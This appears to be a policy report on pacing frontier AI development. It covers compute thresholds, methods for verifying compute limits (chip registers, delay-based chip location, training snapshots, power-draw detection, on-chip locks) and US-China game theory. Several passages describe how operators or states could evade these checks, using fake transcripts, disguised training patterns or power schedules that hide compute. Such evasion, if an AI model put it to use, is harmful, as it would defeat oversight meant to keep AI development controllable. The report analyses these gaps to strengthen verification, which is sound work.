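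Heim and Koessler consider "effective compute" a highly promising refinement. It multiplies the FLOP in a run by the efficiency of the developer's methods relative to those of a reference year. In principle this solves the problem in the worked example, since a run of 3.7 × 10^24 FLOP with methods 27 times as efficient would still count as 10^26. But a regulator would have to measure the efficiency of each company's secret methods.

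Pretraining loss is a possible shortcut because it falls with both more compute and better algorithms. Pachocki wants developers to agree on "common limits", based on perplexity and other measurements, that they won't cross until they can better understand and monitor AI behaviour. Kaplan (2026) replied for Anthropic in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* by publishing the company's own curve. Loss is a good research tool and can forecast a model's strength after pretraining, but it leaves out reinforcement learning. Lorica reports that Anthropic sees two risks in limiting pretraining: developers would rely more on reinforcement learning, which has its own alignment problems, and they could use the wait to find better training methods.

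Error per token is also hard to compare across companies. Anthropic's models divide text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's (Davidmanheim, 2026, *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*). If two models predict a passage equally well, with a total error of 1,000, the one that divides it into 1,000 tokens has an error of 1.0 per token, and the one that divides it into 1,300 has an error of 0.77. Dividing the total error by the number of characters would fix this, as long as everyone used the same secret test passages.

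Thresholds based on tested capability come closest to what regulators care about, and they catch distilled and specialised models that compute thresholds miss. But they can't apply before training. Heim and Koessler see the two kinds of threshold as complements and say it is misguided to argue over which is better.

A trigger based on spending, such as SB 27's $1 billion test, suits rules that apply to companies. If it counts all research spending, a company can't escape it by training more efficiently. A billion dollars would rent enough chips for 20 of the example training runs, so the test protects small developers well, but it also exempts anyone who reaches a dangerous capability cheaply by distilling someone else's model. A further drawback of compute thresholds, described in Hyperdimensional's *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective*, is that they give developers one more reason to find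 ways of using less compute. A spending test also encourages companies to spend less, but they already have strong reasons to do that.

Rules on inference would cover what training thresholds leave out. Ord warns that a threshold that includes inference would depend on how people use a model as well as on the model itself, and suggests that a second, lower training threshold might help. Ansari's *Beyond Training* assesses 20 ways to monitor, verify or restrict inference and finds that the basic technology for 15 is already in commercial use. They work against ordinary users of a cooperative cloud company. None is adequate against a state that runs the models itself, and someone with the weights can fine-tune the model to remove its built-in safeguards. Cloud companies would also have to monitor huge numbers of small requests, which intrudes on customers' privacy much more than detecting one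 enormous training run.

### Evidence that would settle the question

To judge whether a compute threshold for reporting or testing works, regulators need each new model's total training FLOP and its results on tests for dangerous abilities. The EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP works if nearly all of the most dangerous models are above it, but not if several models below it can break into well-defended networks on their own. The European Commission already has the power to demand most of this information.

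How well a fixed cap works depends on what a skilled team can achieve just below it. A government institute could find out by training a model with 10^24 FLOP every year, using the best methods it can get, and testing it with plenty of inference compute. Each run would cost about $1.4 million at the rates used earlier, which is small compared with the cost of a treaty. The institute wouldn't have the leading companies' secret methods, so its results would be a lower bound on what a capped model can do.

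AI companies hold the useful evidence for assessing limits on research compute. Their audited records could show whether research speed falls roughly with the square root of compute, as Parrack estimates, when a company moves chips from research to other work. Assessing limits on pretraining loss would require the same kind of records for reinforcement learning, to show how much capability a developer can still add after pretraining stops.

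From February 2027, data centres will need licences to continue their existing rentals to Chinese companies, and this will test the export controls. If many of these rentals end and the best Chinese models are still only three or four months behind a year later, on both private and public tests, compute matters less than supporters of the controls believe.

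## Can compliance be verified?

A limit on compute only works if someone can check that developers and states keep to it. The checker might be a regulator, a rival government or an international agency. It has to find out where the chips are, how many there are, what they are computing, and whether anyone is hiding more. No single method covers all four. A perfect log of a chip's work, for example, is of little use if the owner has a second, secret data centre.

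Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) point out in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* that someone who wants to cheat needs to evade only one of these checks and will choose the weakest. If inspectors caught 95% of false declarations about known chips but found only 30% of hidden data centres, anyone planning a violation would hide a data centre, and the scheme would catch only about 30% of violations.

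### Records, satellites and inspections

Checking paperwork is the easiest way to start. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) assesses ten methods that the US could introduce within about a year. In one of them, auditors pick chips at random and trace them through invoices, shipping papers and warehouse records to the data centre. This exposes little beyond customers' names and purchases. But people can forge documents, and many chips pass through small resellers, so Avellar and Grunewald rate the method's effectiveness as low.

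A register of every chip would be a stronger check. Fewer than two dozen factories in the world could make suitable chips at the time of Shavit (2023), so *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* suggests registering chips there and then recording each later owner. The register would have to be very accurate. If it missed 1% of the about 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025, 200,000 would be unaccounted for, enough for 12 clusters the size of the 16,000-chip example.

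Satellite images, infrared images and electricity records can help find the missing chips, and they expose almost no commercial secrets. They work best for large sites such as the example cluster, which draws about 20 megawatts. A cluster of 16 chips, the limit in MIRI's draft treaty, fits in two servers and draws about 20 kilowatts, so it would be easy to miss in an office building. Ansari considers coarse power monitoring usable now.

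Inspectors can visit a site and compare serial numbers with the register. Avellar and Grunewald rate such visits as highly effective, but expensive enough to reserve for risky exports. Inspectors can also be fooled. A 2026 indictment of three men affiliated with the server maker Super Micro alleges a trick with replica servers like the one in the Megaspeed case. According to the indictment, the replicas had serial-number stickers, and one of the men posed as an assistant from a local law firm. Inspectors can't rely on stickers and should also check the identity of the people they meet. Video tours are cheaper, but a company could stage them or fake the pictures with AI.

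Another option is to ask the owner to send back a few chips at short notice. If a tenth of the chips have gone to another country, a request for 22 chips chosen at random has a 90% chance of including at least one of the missing chips. Avellar and Grunewald think this would be highly effective, though export authorities don't yet do it.

### Evaluators inside companies

An inventory of chips doesn't show what they are computing, so several proposals, including Amodei's and California's AB 1, would place outside evaluators in the companies. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* argues that inspectors who could read digital records, question staff and examine the hardware would make an unapproved training run extremely hard to hide.

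Embedded evaluators could plausibly verify compliance at a company that cooperates. They could check an internal-use delay by seeing which model the engineers were using for research, which satellites and power meters can't show. They could also notice if the company's daily work didn't match its audited compute disclosures. But they couldn't inspect a project that nobody had told them about. The company would also have to trust them with its algorithms and plans, which would make the evaluators targets for spies. A government would be very reluctant to give a rival's citizens that much access.

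Employees can report violations themselves. Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programmes ready to use but can't say how well they would work, because that depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are. Suppose each person who knows has a 1% chance of reporting it. If 200 people know, the chance of at least one report is:

1 − 0.99^200 ≈ 87%

If only 20 people know, the chance falls to 18%. Colleagues share many of the same loyalties and fears, so the real chances may be lower, especially if their own government ordered the violation.

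### How a reply delay limits a chip's distance

A chip can show roughly where it is by answering a message quickly. A server at a known location sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs the number with a secret key stored inside it and sends it back. Light travels 300 kilometres in a millisecond, no signal is faster, and the message has to make the trip twice. So:

maximum distance in km = 300 × reply time in milliseconds ÷ 2

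A reply within one millisecond means the chip is at most 150 kilometres away. *D-GATE* (2023) reports the reply times from a data centre in Paris to three others:

| Location | True distance | Reply time | Maximum distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neighbouring data centre in Paris | Very short | 0.668 ms | 100 km |
| Madrid | 1,052 km | 18.5 ms | 2,775 km |
| Northern Virginia | 6,338 km | 76.6 ms | 11,490 km |

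The limits are generous because signals travel about a third slower in glass fibre, cables take detours, and computers need time to respond. An owner can delay a reply but not speed it up, so a chip in Madrid could pass for one in Virginia but not one in Paris.

Timing a chip's replies to a server can locate the chip precisely enough for export controls. Suppose an American exporter wants to know whether chips it sold to a Malaysian company have gone to China. If a server in Singapore gets a reply from a chip within 10 milliseconds, the chip is no more than 1,500 kilometres away, while the Chinese mainland is over 2,000 kilometres from Singapore. A slower reply wouldn't prove that the chip had moved, but it would be a reason to send an inspector.

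*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) explains that, with several servers, the chip has to be in the area where all their circles overlap. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) tested this with a real data centre and 11 false locations around the world. The reply times ruled out nine of the false locations and were consistent with the true one.

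A location check exposes little beyond a chip's location. H100s already have security features that could support it, and Ansari cites an estimate that a network of several dozen servers would cost less than $1 million over several years. Avellar and Grunewald think it could be ready in about a year, which makes the bills on chip location look practical. But the check depends on the secret key staying inside the chip, and it doesn't work while a chip is in a warehouse. It also can't show who is renting the chip, so it would do little to enforce the remote-access rule of November 2026.

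### Shavit's snapshots

Avellar and Grunewald suggest that auditors check cloud companies' usage records, but the companies write these records themselves, and they don't show what the customer computed. Shavit proposes that the chips produce better evidence:

1. At random moments, the chip's built-in software copies the part of the model that is in its memory and records a hash of the copy.
2. The developer keeps a transcript of every training run, including the data, the settings and intermediate versions of the model.
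3. Inspectors choose chips at random, look for signs of tampering and read the hashes.
4. For each hash, the developer has to provide a transcript that accounts for it. A small computer cluster that both sides trust, with no outside connection, repeats short stretches of the training to see whether the results match.

The trusted cluster then tests whether the run broke any rules. Inspectors learn only the results, so the developer's data and model can stay secret.

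The scheme needs surprisingly few inspections. Suppose a rule bans training runs above 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP, and a company with 100,000 H100s secretly uses 16,000 of them for the example run of 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP. Only snapshots from the second half of the run prove a violation, because the company could have stopped at the limit. The second half lasts about a month. If chips save a snapshot every ten days on average, the chance that a given chip in the run saves at least one in 30 days is:

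1 − e^(−3) ≈ 95%

Since 16% of the company's chips are in the run, a chip chosen at random contains proof with a probability of:

0.16 × 0.95 ≈ 15.2%

For a 90% chance of finding at least one such chip, inspectors have to check:

log(0.1) ÷ log(1 − 0.152) ≈ 14 chips

Checking 28 would raise the chance to 99%. The company would gain little by using fewer chips for longer. With 1,600 chips, inspectors would have to check about 150 in total, but the second half of the run would last ten months, so they would still need only 15 a month.

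The search is harder when inspectors don't know which company to suspect. To find the same run among 20 million H100s worldwide, they would have to check about 3,000 chips a month. Shavit calculated in 2023 that finding a run of 10^25 FLOP among 10 million chips faster than the H100 would take about 232 inspectors, slightly fewer than the IAEA had.

The transcripts are the weak part of the scheme. Even an exact repeat of a training run gives slightly different results, so inspectors have to tolerate small discrepancies, and researchers have fooled earlier versions of the test with fake transcripts. Shavit leaves the design of a secure and efficient test as an open problem. Owners would also need an exemption for chips that do other work, such as climate modelling, until inspectors could reliably tell that work from training. Many chips already in use lack the security features that the scheme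 requires.

### Recognising training from power use

Researchers have tried simpler ways to detect training that don't require access to the model. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) used readings that Nvidia's chips already report, such as temperature and power. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (Gargiulo and Kulp, 2026) and *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) both used a sensor clamped around the power cables of an H200. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) simulated a single meter for a whole data centre.

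| Source | Test | Main result | Result against disguised training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and Tajdari | 1,404 runs on nine types of Nvidia chip | 98.2% accuracy, with 3.06% false positives | 43–87% accuracy in the hardest cases |
| Gargiulo and Kulp | 930 five-second recordings from one chip | 97% accuracy | 48–88% detected in the hardest case; at least 98% with an extra rule |
| Kimpson | 23.4 hours of recordings from one chip | One false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work | All 188 hidden episodes detected |
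| Kimpson and colleagues | Simulated data centre | At least 96% of five-minute samples detected, with 1% false alarms | At least 87% of runs detected over a day |

A site-wide power meter can detect training because the chips alternate about once a second between computing at high power and exchanging data at lower power. Power use is less regular when the chips are running models for customers. Developers can disguise the training pattern, but in small-scale tests by Kimpson and colleagues, the most effective disguise took 93–267% more compute to train an equally good model.

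A cloud company can use the readings that chips report to monitor its customers, because the customers don't control the machine that collects the readings. A state that owns the chips could falsify the readings. Kimpson's method avoids this problem by using an external sensor, but it relies on recording the permitted work first and later flagging anything else. If the operator secretly trains a model during that recording, the monitor may classify training as normal and give no warning.

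Even a low false positive rate produces many false alarms in a large cluster. Among 10,000 chips that are only serving customers, a rate of 3.06% would wrongly flag about 306 as training. One false alarm per chip every 8.8 hours would add up to over 1,100 an hour across the cluster. A real training run should set off thousands of alarms together, so inspectors could ignore isolated ones, but none of these experiments used more than eight chips at once.

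Measuring how much computing took place is harder than recognising training. The energy per operation depends on the data, the number format and the chip's voltage, all of which the operator controls. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, measured this effect on Nvidia A100 chips. In the worst case, a power reading couldn't rule out hidden work equal to 116% of the machine's declared capacity. The figure can exceed 100% because hidden work may use a faster number format. A schedule designed to hide work from the meter concealed at least 41%.

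The limit fell to 5.9% when inspectors could repeat the declared work under known conditions and other restrictions were in place. If the same percentage applied to a site with 100,000 H100s, the hidden share would still equal the peak output of 5,900 chips, which could complete the example run in about 71 days at perfect efficiency.

Sensors can also leak secrets. Gargiulo and Kulp note that other researchers have used physical signals from chips to recover the design and parameters of neural networks. Their own results hardly changed when they kept only one reading in 256, so an agreement could specify a slower sensor that captures less.

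### Network taps and controls inside chips

A network tap copies the data passing along a cable. Baker and colleagues suggest placing taps between chips, so that a trusted cluster can compare the traffic with the work the developer declared. This could reveal a great deal about what the chips are doing, but the traffic includes the model and customers' requests, which spies could steal through a badly protected tap. Baker and colleagues still list the taps and the analysis of their data as research problems.

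*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes tapping only the links between a data centre and the outside world. The taps would make it harder to send out the results of secret work but wouldn't directly prevent the work. They would have to cover every link, since the example model could be sent out over a single fast link in about a minute.

Controls inside the chip could be the most powerful. A meter could count the FLOP a chip performs, and a lock could slow or stop the chip when its licence ran out. One design that Ansari reviews would place 10,000 small locks across an H100, each with up to 40,000 transistors:

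(10,000 × 40,000) ÷ 80 billion = 0.5% of the chip's transistors

The main obstacle is therefore security rather than space, because the owner has the chip and plenty of time to attack it. Ansari argues that the locks don't have to be unbreakable as long as tampering leaves traces that inspectors can find. Even a state couldn't easily alter thousands of chips one by one, though it might corrupt their design or manufacture, which would affect all of them.

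Existing chips provide part of what such controls need. The H100 has a feature called confidential computing, which lets it run a program in a protected area and prove to an outsider which program it ran. The UK AI Security Institute has used this kind of technology to run confidential safety tests in a pilot with Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined. The pilot is encouraging for small tests of a model, but Baker and colleagues expect that skilled attackers could break current versions of the technology. Ansari wrote in April 2026 that H100s couldn't yet use the feature across the many chips that frontier training requires.

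Ansari adopts an estimate by Onni Aarne and colleagues that chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop full on-chip metering, and that it would take about four more years before enough chips had it. If a serious programme began now, the meters would become widespread sometime between mid-2032 and the end of 2034. That would be much too late if the AI Futures Project's forecasts for automated AI research are right. The meters would still be useful if progress is slower or if a treaty lasts for decades. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals for international agreements, four of which rely on verification built into chips.

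A lock is also harder to accept than a meter, because whoever issues the licences could shut down another country's data centres. Requiring several governments to approve each large run would spread that power, but Ansari considers such designs speculative. A meter that only reports totals would not let anyone shut down a data centre, and it would reveal much less than a network tap.

### Six layers of checks

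Baker and colleagues would combine chip security features, network taps, analogue sensors such as power meters, whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and national intelligence. They limit their study to activities that occupy thousands of advanced chips for several months. Each of these six layers would offer separate evidence of a violation. If three layers each had a 60% chance of catching it, and their failures were unrelated, the combined chance would be:

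1 − 0.4^3 ≈ 94%

The layers may not fail independently, though, because the taps and the analogue sensors would both need trusted clusters to analyse their data. Someone who compromised those clusters could defeat both layers. Baker and colleagues conclude that whistleblowers and interviews could provide some assurance fairly soon, but that operators will probably be able to evade the technical layers until research progresses substantially.

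### What inspectors can check now

| Rule | Position in December 2026 | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Known developers must report large training runs | Mostly checkable from cloud bills and audits | Companies that own their chips write their own records |
| Exported chips must stay in approved countries | Partly checkable; delay-based checks could start in about a year | Chips in storage, and chips already smuggled |
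| Developers must limit research compute or delay internal use | Checkable only from inside a cooperating company | No reliable outside signal separates AI research from other work |
| States must not carry out very large training runs | Inspectors could find most large sites but not confirm what a hostile state runs there | Secure logs, tested sensors and a complete chip register |
| Nobody may carry out small training runs or banned research | Not checkable with confidence | A few chips, or ordinary computers, may be enough |

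Reporting duties and export rules are the easiest to verify because a government can inspect companies' records and punish false statements. MIRI's draft treaty would require much more verification because it covers small clusters and research. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) lists 28 possible mechanisms for checking limits on research, including some for finding secret projects. The list is a good start for researchers, but it gives a state little assurance that a rival has stopped restricted research.

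Baker and colleagues recommend pilot programmes in which one team tries to defeat the checks. A convincing trial would take place in a working data centre with several thousand chips and real customers. One team would hide training runs among the normal work, and another, which didn't know how many there were, would look for them with power meters, taps and sampled logs. Suppose it found all of 29 hidden runs. A method that detected only 90% of such runs would be unlikely to do that well:

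0.9^29 ≈ 4.7%

The sponsors could then be about 95% confident that the true detection rate was above 90%, at least for those kinds of disguise. The hiding team should study the results and try again, as a determined state would. A third team should try to extract the model and customers' data from the sensor readings. The sponsors would also need to agree in advance on how many false alarms to tolerate, perhaps one a month for the whole site.

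Methods for finding secret data centres would need a separate trial. A friendly government could withhold the locations of some of its own sites, large and small, and let outside analysts search for them using satellite images, electricity records and chip sales.

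## Would rivals follow, or gain from others' restraint?

Good inspections can show a government that its rival is keeping to a limit, but they can't make either government want a limit. A country that holds back its own developers risks letting a rival overtake it. The problem is most serious between the US and China.

### A two-player game

Suppose each country can either pace its developers or race, and has to choose without knowing what the other will do. The payoffs below are invented. Higher is better, and the American payoff comes first.

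| | China paces | China races |
|---|---|---|
| US paces | 6, 6 | 2, 10 |
| US races | 10, 2 | 4, 4 |

Each country does better by racing, whatever the other does. It gets 10 instead of 6 if the other paces, and 4 instead of 2 if the other races. Both therefore race and get 4, although both would prefer the 6 they would get if both paced. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. A promise to pace wouldn't help, because each side would still do better by breaking it.

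Restraint can survive if the game repeats. Suppose the payoffs arrive every month and a deal would run for two years. A country that cheats gains an extra 4 a month until its rival notices. After that both race, and the cheater gets 2 a month less than the deal would have given it. If the rival takes d months to notice, cheating pays only if:

4d > 2 × (24 − d), or d > 8

Inspectors would therefore have to catch cheating within eight months. This deadline assumes that punishment would still matter by then. If recursive self-improvement can give a cheater a decisive lead in a few months, other countries or companies may no longer be able to punish it.

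### When both sides fear losing control

So far the game ignores the possibility that nobody controls the AI that wins the race. Suppose both governments put the chance of losing control at 20% if one country races, 25% if both do, and zero if both pace. Suppose also that a loss of control is worth −20 to each country, whoever caused it. Racing alone is then worth:

(0.8 × 10) − (0.2 × 20) = 4

The same calculation for the other cases gives a different game:

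| | China paces | China races |
|---|---|---|
| US paces | 6, 6 | −2.4, 4 |
| US races | 4, −2.4 | −2, −2 |

Mutual pacing is now stable, because a country that breaks the deal lowers its own payoff from 6 to 4. Mutual racing is also stable, because a country whose rival races gets −2 by racing and −2.4 by holding back. This is a stag hunt, in which the outcome depends on trust. With these numbers a little trust is enough, since the US does better by pacing if it sees more than a one-in-six chance that China will pace too.

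Both governments have to be afraid, however. If either puts the risk of racing alone, p, below about 13%, it would rather race while the other paces:

10 × (1 − p) − 20p > 6, or p < 13%

Amodei argues that the risk of disaster from AI depends on how carefully people build it, so he rejects the comparison to rolling dice with fixed odds. That is a good reason for pacing, but if each government believes its own engineers are the careful ones, each may think the risk from its own racing is low enough to make racing attractive.

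A country that was frightened enough might hold back regardless of what its rival did. In this example, it would hold back if a second racer raised the risk from 20% to more than about 27%. Nobody has a good estimate of how much risk a second racer adds.

The payoff of 10 for winning may also be too high. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) accepts that the US can't simply stop while China continues, but questions the assumption that the US would control an AI powerful enough to decide the contest. Bauschard also asks how China would react to an overwhelming American advantage. If it reacted with sabotage or a military threat, the advantage would be worth less than 10.

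### How long a leader can pace alone

The leader can slow down for a while before its rival catches up. Suppose the US is six months ahead and slows to half speed while China continues at full speed. China gains half a month every month and catches up after a year.

Some supporters of pacing argue that China would slow down too, because it would have less American research to copy and fewer strong models to distil. Parrack's estimate implies that a leading Chinese developer does research about 53% as fast as an American one at equal capability. If it still stays a constant distance behind, the other 47% of its speed has to come from somewhere, and copying is the obvious candidate. Suppose the gains from copying halve when American progress halves. China's speed would then be:

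0.53 + (0.47 × 0.5) ≈ 0.76

At that speed, China would need about 23 months to close the six-month gap. This is probably near the upper end of what the argument supports, because it attributes to copying the entire 47% that Parrack's estimate leaves unexplained. Some of that share may come from Chinese developers' own algorithms, or from smuggled and rented chips that the estimate left out.

The benefit also depends on what the pacing rule restricts. California's SB 27 would let a company sell a new model during the internal-use delay. A Chinese developer could collect the model's outputs and train on them before the American company was allowed to use the model in its own research. A delay on public release would leave less to copy, but would also keep the model from customers.

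### The compute gap to 2030

Rhodium Group has forecast how American policy would affect the compute gap between the US and China. In its transactional scenario, Trump lets Chinese companies rent American chips remotely through the big US cloud companies. In its strict scenario, the US stops unregulated rentals and smuggling and withdraws the licences for selling Nvidia's H200 to China. The forecast gap in 2027 is twelvefold in the strict scenario, compared with sixfold in the transactional one.

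The last column of the table is a separate calculation. It shows the gap in research compute if only American companies obeyed the 15% cap discussed earlier and Chinese companies cut nothing. The cap would reduce the American companies' research compute by a factor of about 4.3.

| US policy | China's chip production | Gap in 2027 | Gap in 2030 | Research gap in 2030 if only the US paces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
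| Transactional | Weak growth | 7 times | 5 times | 1.2 times |
| Transactional | Strong growth | 7 times | 3 times | 0.7 times |
| Strict | Weak growth | 12 times | 17 times | 4 times |
| Strict | Strong growth | 12 times | 5 times | 1.2 times |

In the second row, the US would have less research compute than China by 2030, so it could hardly keep such a cap alone. In the third, it could keep the cap and stay well ahead. These are national totals, though, and include a lot of compute that frontier developers don't use.

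China's own chip production matters so much under strict enforcement because that policy removes most of its other sources of compute. If American compute in 2030 is set at 100 in every case, China has about 6 under strict enforcement with weak production and 20 with strong production. Under the transactional policy, it has 20 with weak production and 33 with strong production. Strong production adds roughly 13 or 14 under either policy, but this more than triples China's compute under strict enforcement and raises it by only two-thirds under the transactional policy.

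Nobody outside China knows how fast production will grow. Equipment and memory are still bottlenecks, but the government is spending heavily. Hart (2026), in *AI Hardware Split as China Targets 9,800 Exaflops by 2030*, reports planned investment of $532 billion over five years, and says that DeepSeek plans to install 160,000 Huawei chips at a site in Inner Mongolia. If the 2030 target in the title counts 16-bit operations, it is equivalent to:

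(9.8 × 10^21) ÷ (9.89 × 10^14) ≈ 9.9 million H100s

That is about half of what vendors had sold worldwide by the end of 2025, so it would be a modest total by 2030. American Compass' *Protecting American AI Dominance from China's Globalization Playbook* describes Chinese production as severely constrained and at least one generation behind. American Compass wants to ban all sales of advanced chips to China, but its assessment fits the other evidence. The number of working chips Huawei delivers each year would be a better guide to the 2030 gap than any announced target.

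### Do export controls buy time or lose leverage?

Anthropic thinks the controls give the US more time. Testifying to the Senate for the company, Chhabra (2025) called access to advanced chips and chipmaking tools the "most significant, controllable factor" that could let China close the gap. Rhodium describes Anthropic as arguing that the US can limit the pace of its own developers only if it also slows China.

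By contrast, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and others argue, according to Rhodium, that tighter export controls speed up China's drive for self-reliance and waste a chance to keep it dependent on American compute. Kerpen makes a similar argument in a *Washington Times* opinion piece, calling export controls "sanctions on ourselves".

Rhodium's figures favour Anthropic's reading, at least until 2030. Even if Huang is right that Chinese chip production would grow strongly under strict controls and weakly under a transactional policy, the gap in 2030 would be fivefold under either policy, and strict controls would give the US a much larger lead in 2027. Huang's argument therefore depends on what happens after 2030, or on the value of dependence as leverage.

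That leverage exists only if China buys the chips. AI Frontiers' *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China* cites reports that Chinese companies had ordered more than two million H200s. But Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent spoke in November of a "paucity of orders", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Perhaps Chinese companies want the chips but their government is discouraging them from buying, which would fit Rhodium's view that Beijing is trying to do without American chips.

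AI Frontiers suggests a compromise. The US would peg the performance of its exported chips to that of China's own, and aim for a fixed lead instead of the largest possible one. Chinese buyers would have less reason to support Huawei if American chips of similar quality were available. The US would also have to limit the number it sold, since enough H200s could still train a competitive model.

### Threatening China to get a deal

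*How to Make an AI Deal With China* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026), a Lawfare article published in October, argues that China won't accept a pacing deal that leaves it permanently in second place. It therefore proposes using the controls as a bargaining tool, with the US ready to threaten "throttling", or tighter trade limits, to bring about a deal that binds both countries.

In the first game, if there is no deal, both countries race and China's payoff is 4. Suppose the US offers a deal that would keep China behind and is worth only 3 to it. China would refuse unless the threatened throttling would lower its payoff from racing by more than 1. But a deal accepted for that reason lasts only as long as the threat does. If China's chip production grows strongly, throttling will hurt it less each year, and it will have less reason to stay in the deal.

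China will believe the threat only if the US is willing to bear the cost of carrying it out. The US record on this is mixed. The National Interest's *Washington's Willingness to Sell New Chips Shows China's Growing Strength* (2025) attributed the easing of chip controls that December to fear of trade disruption. American companies also have a lot to lose, since Chinese orders made up more than 20% of sales at Nvidia, Intel and Qualcomm in 2022, according to Lawfare.

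Since then the US has shown more resolve. Its remote-access rule took effect on 19 November, the day Trump met Xi in Shenzhen, and four days later the Commerce Department added Megaspeed and six other Southeast Asian companies to its export blacklist. China has good reason to believe that the US can tighten controls, but less reason to believe that it would loosen them in return for a deal. If China doesn't expect a deal to loosen controls, the threat of tighter ones gives it no incentive to bargain.

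Fairness may be harder to achieve than credibility. If both countries limited research to 15% of their compute, the US would keep its twelvefold advantage. An equal ceiling in H100-equivalents would eliminate that advantage, and Congress would probably object. The ceilings could instead start far apart and converge as inspections proved reliable. This would meet Salib's condition, because China would be behind at first but not permanently.

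Chinese officials may also distrust the precedent of Soviet–American nuclear coordination, which Americans like to cite. Townhall's *Trump Has the Cards for an AI Deal With China* recounts that when its author mentioned it to a counterpart in Beijing, the counterpart replied, "That did not end well for the Soviet Union." A single remark doesn't establish a government's position, but it suggests how a weaker party might see a deal that the stronger one proposes and backs with threats.

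The biggest obstacle to a mutual deal is that the US isn't offering to limit the pace of its own AI development, and US threats can't produce such a deal while it refuses to do so. *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that when the US and Chinese leaders agreed on an AI alert system in September, Trump said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

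### What the two governments have agreed

China and the United States held their first AI dialogue in September, during their eighth round of trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Xi then visited Washington from 23 to 25 September. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) gives the Chinese text of the results, under which the two sides would set up an AI Dialogue to exchange views on risks and benefits, hold the next exchange in November, and establish a communication channel for AI incidents.

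*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the White House version, which is nearly identical to the Chinese text but uses "Super Intelligence" instead of "AI" and puts the next exchange "by" November. Neither version defines an incident or sets a deadline for reporting one. The summit produced no major breakthroughs, but analysts told CBS News that the new working groups could help keep disputes from escalating.

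The results of the Shenzhen meeting on 19 November are less certain. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that Xi called for coordination against AI safety risks and said the two countries should ensure AI always remains under human control. In Xinhua's longer Chinese-language account, Trump lists superintelligence, farm products and energy as areas for cooperation. Neither account mentions military AI.

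The next day, Bessent told CNBC that the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made by AI. Udinmwen (2026) notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how this would work. Xi and President Biden had already made a narrower agreement in November 2024 that a human must control any decision to use nuclear weapons, according to China Focus' *The Window Before the Workarounds* (2026).

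| Commitment or statement | Who has stated it | Status |
|---|---|---|
| AI Dialogue on risks and benefits | Both governments, in September | Agreed text |
| Channel for AI incidents | Both governments, in September | Agreed text, without published procedures |
| Exchange of practices for testing models before release | Bessent, before the Shenzhen meeting | An American expectation |
| AI must remain under human control | Xi, in China's accounts of the Shenzhen meeting | A Chinese position |
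| Humans must take part in military decisions | Bessent, after the Shenzhen meeting | An American account, absent from China's |

Xi's statements suggest China's leadership takes loss of control seriously, or at least wants to appear to. Trump has repeatedly dismissed the idea that AI could threaten humanity, according to *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026), though Bessent has named runaway AI as one of two risks that need the leaders' attention. In the second game, mutual pacing is stable only if both governments rate the risk high enough, and judging by the two leaders' public statements, Trump is the one who doesn't. But Xi hasn't said China would slow its own developers, and China could call for human control while still racing.

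### What would show that a deal is possible

Even a government that intends to race can easily make statements about human control. A government's conduct is better evidence that it wants a deal when the same conduct would be expensive or embarrassing for a government that didn't.

Lifland recommends an early pause, partly to show China that the US is serious. Of the possible signals, this would require the greatest sacrifice. If China seemed determined to race anyway, the US would resume development, as slowly as it could without losing, and try to slow China down. A two-month pause would use up at most two months of the American lead, though American companies would have to trust their government to end it on time.

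The two governments could also send each other less demanding signals. Either could use the incident channel to report a failure at one of its own companies before the news became public, with enough detail for the other to protect itself. Gilad Abiri (2026), in a commentary for the Chinese outlet Caixin, points out that such a channel works only after something has gone wrong, and suggests that the two countries next discuss what developers must do before releasing a powerful system. Either country could show that it meant to enforce such duties by holding back one of its own leading models that had failed a safety test. Each could also let the other's experts watch a test, or try out inspections at a single data centre.

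Other conduct would count against a deal, such as a government using the channel only to make accusations, moving its best developers into a secret military programme, or buying far more chips than its companies could use.

Trade disputes could also disrupt the talks, since the first AI dialogue took place inside the trade negotiations. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in Miami in mid-December, and their trade truce runs until 10 January 2027 (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). If the truce lapsed and the two governments kept reporting AI incidents to each other, that would be a good sign that both wanted the channel for its own sake.
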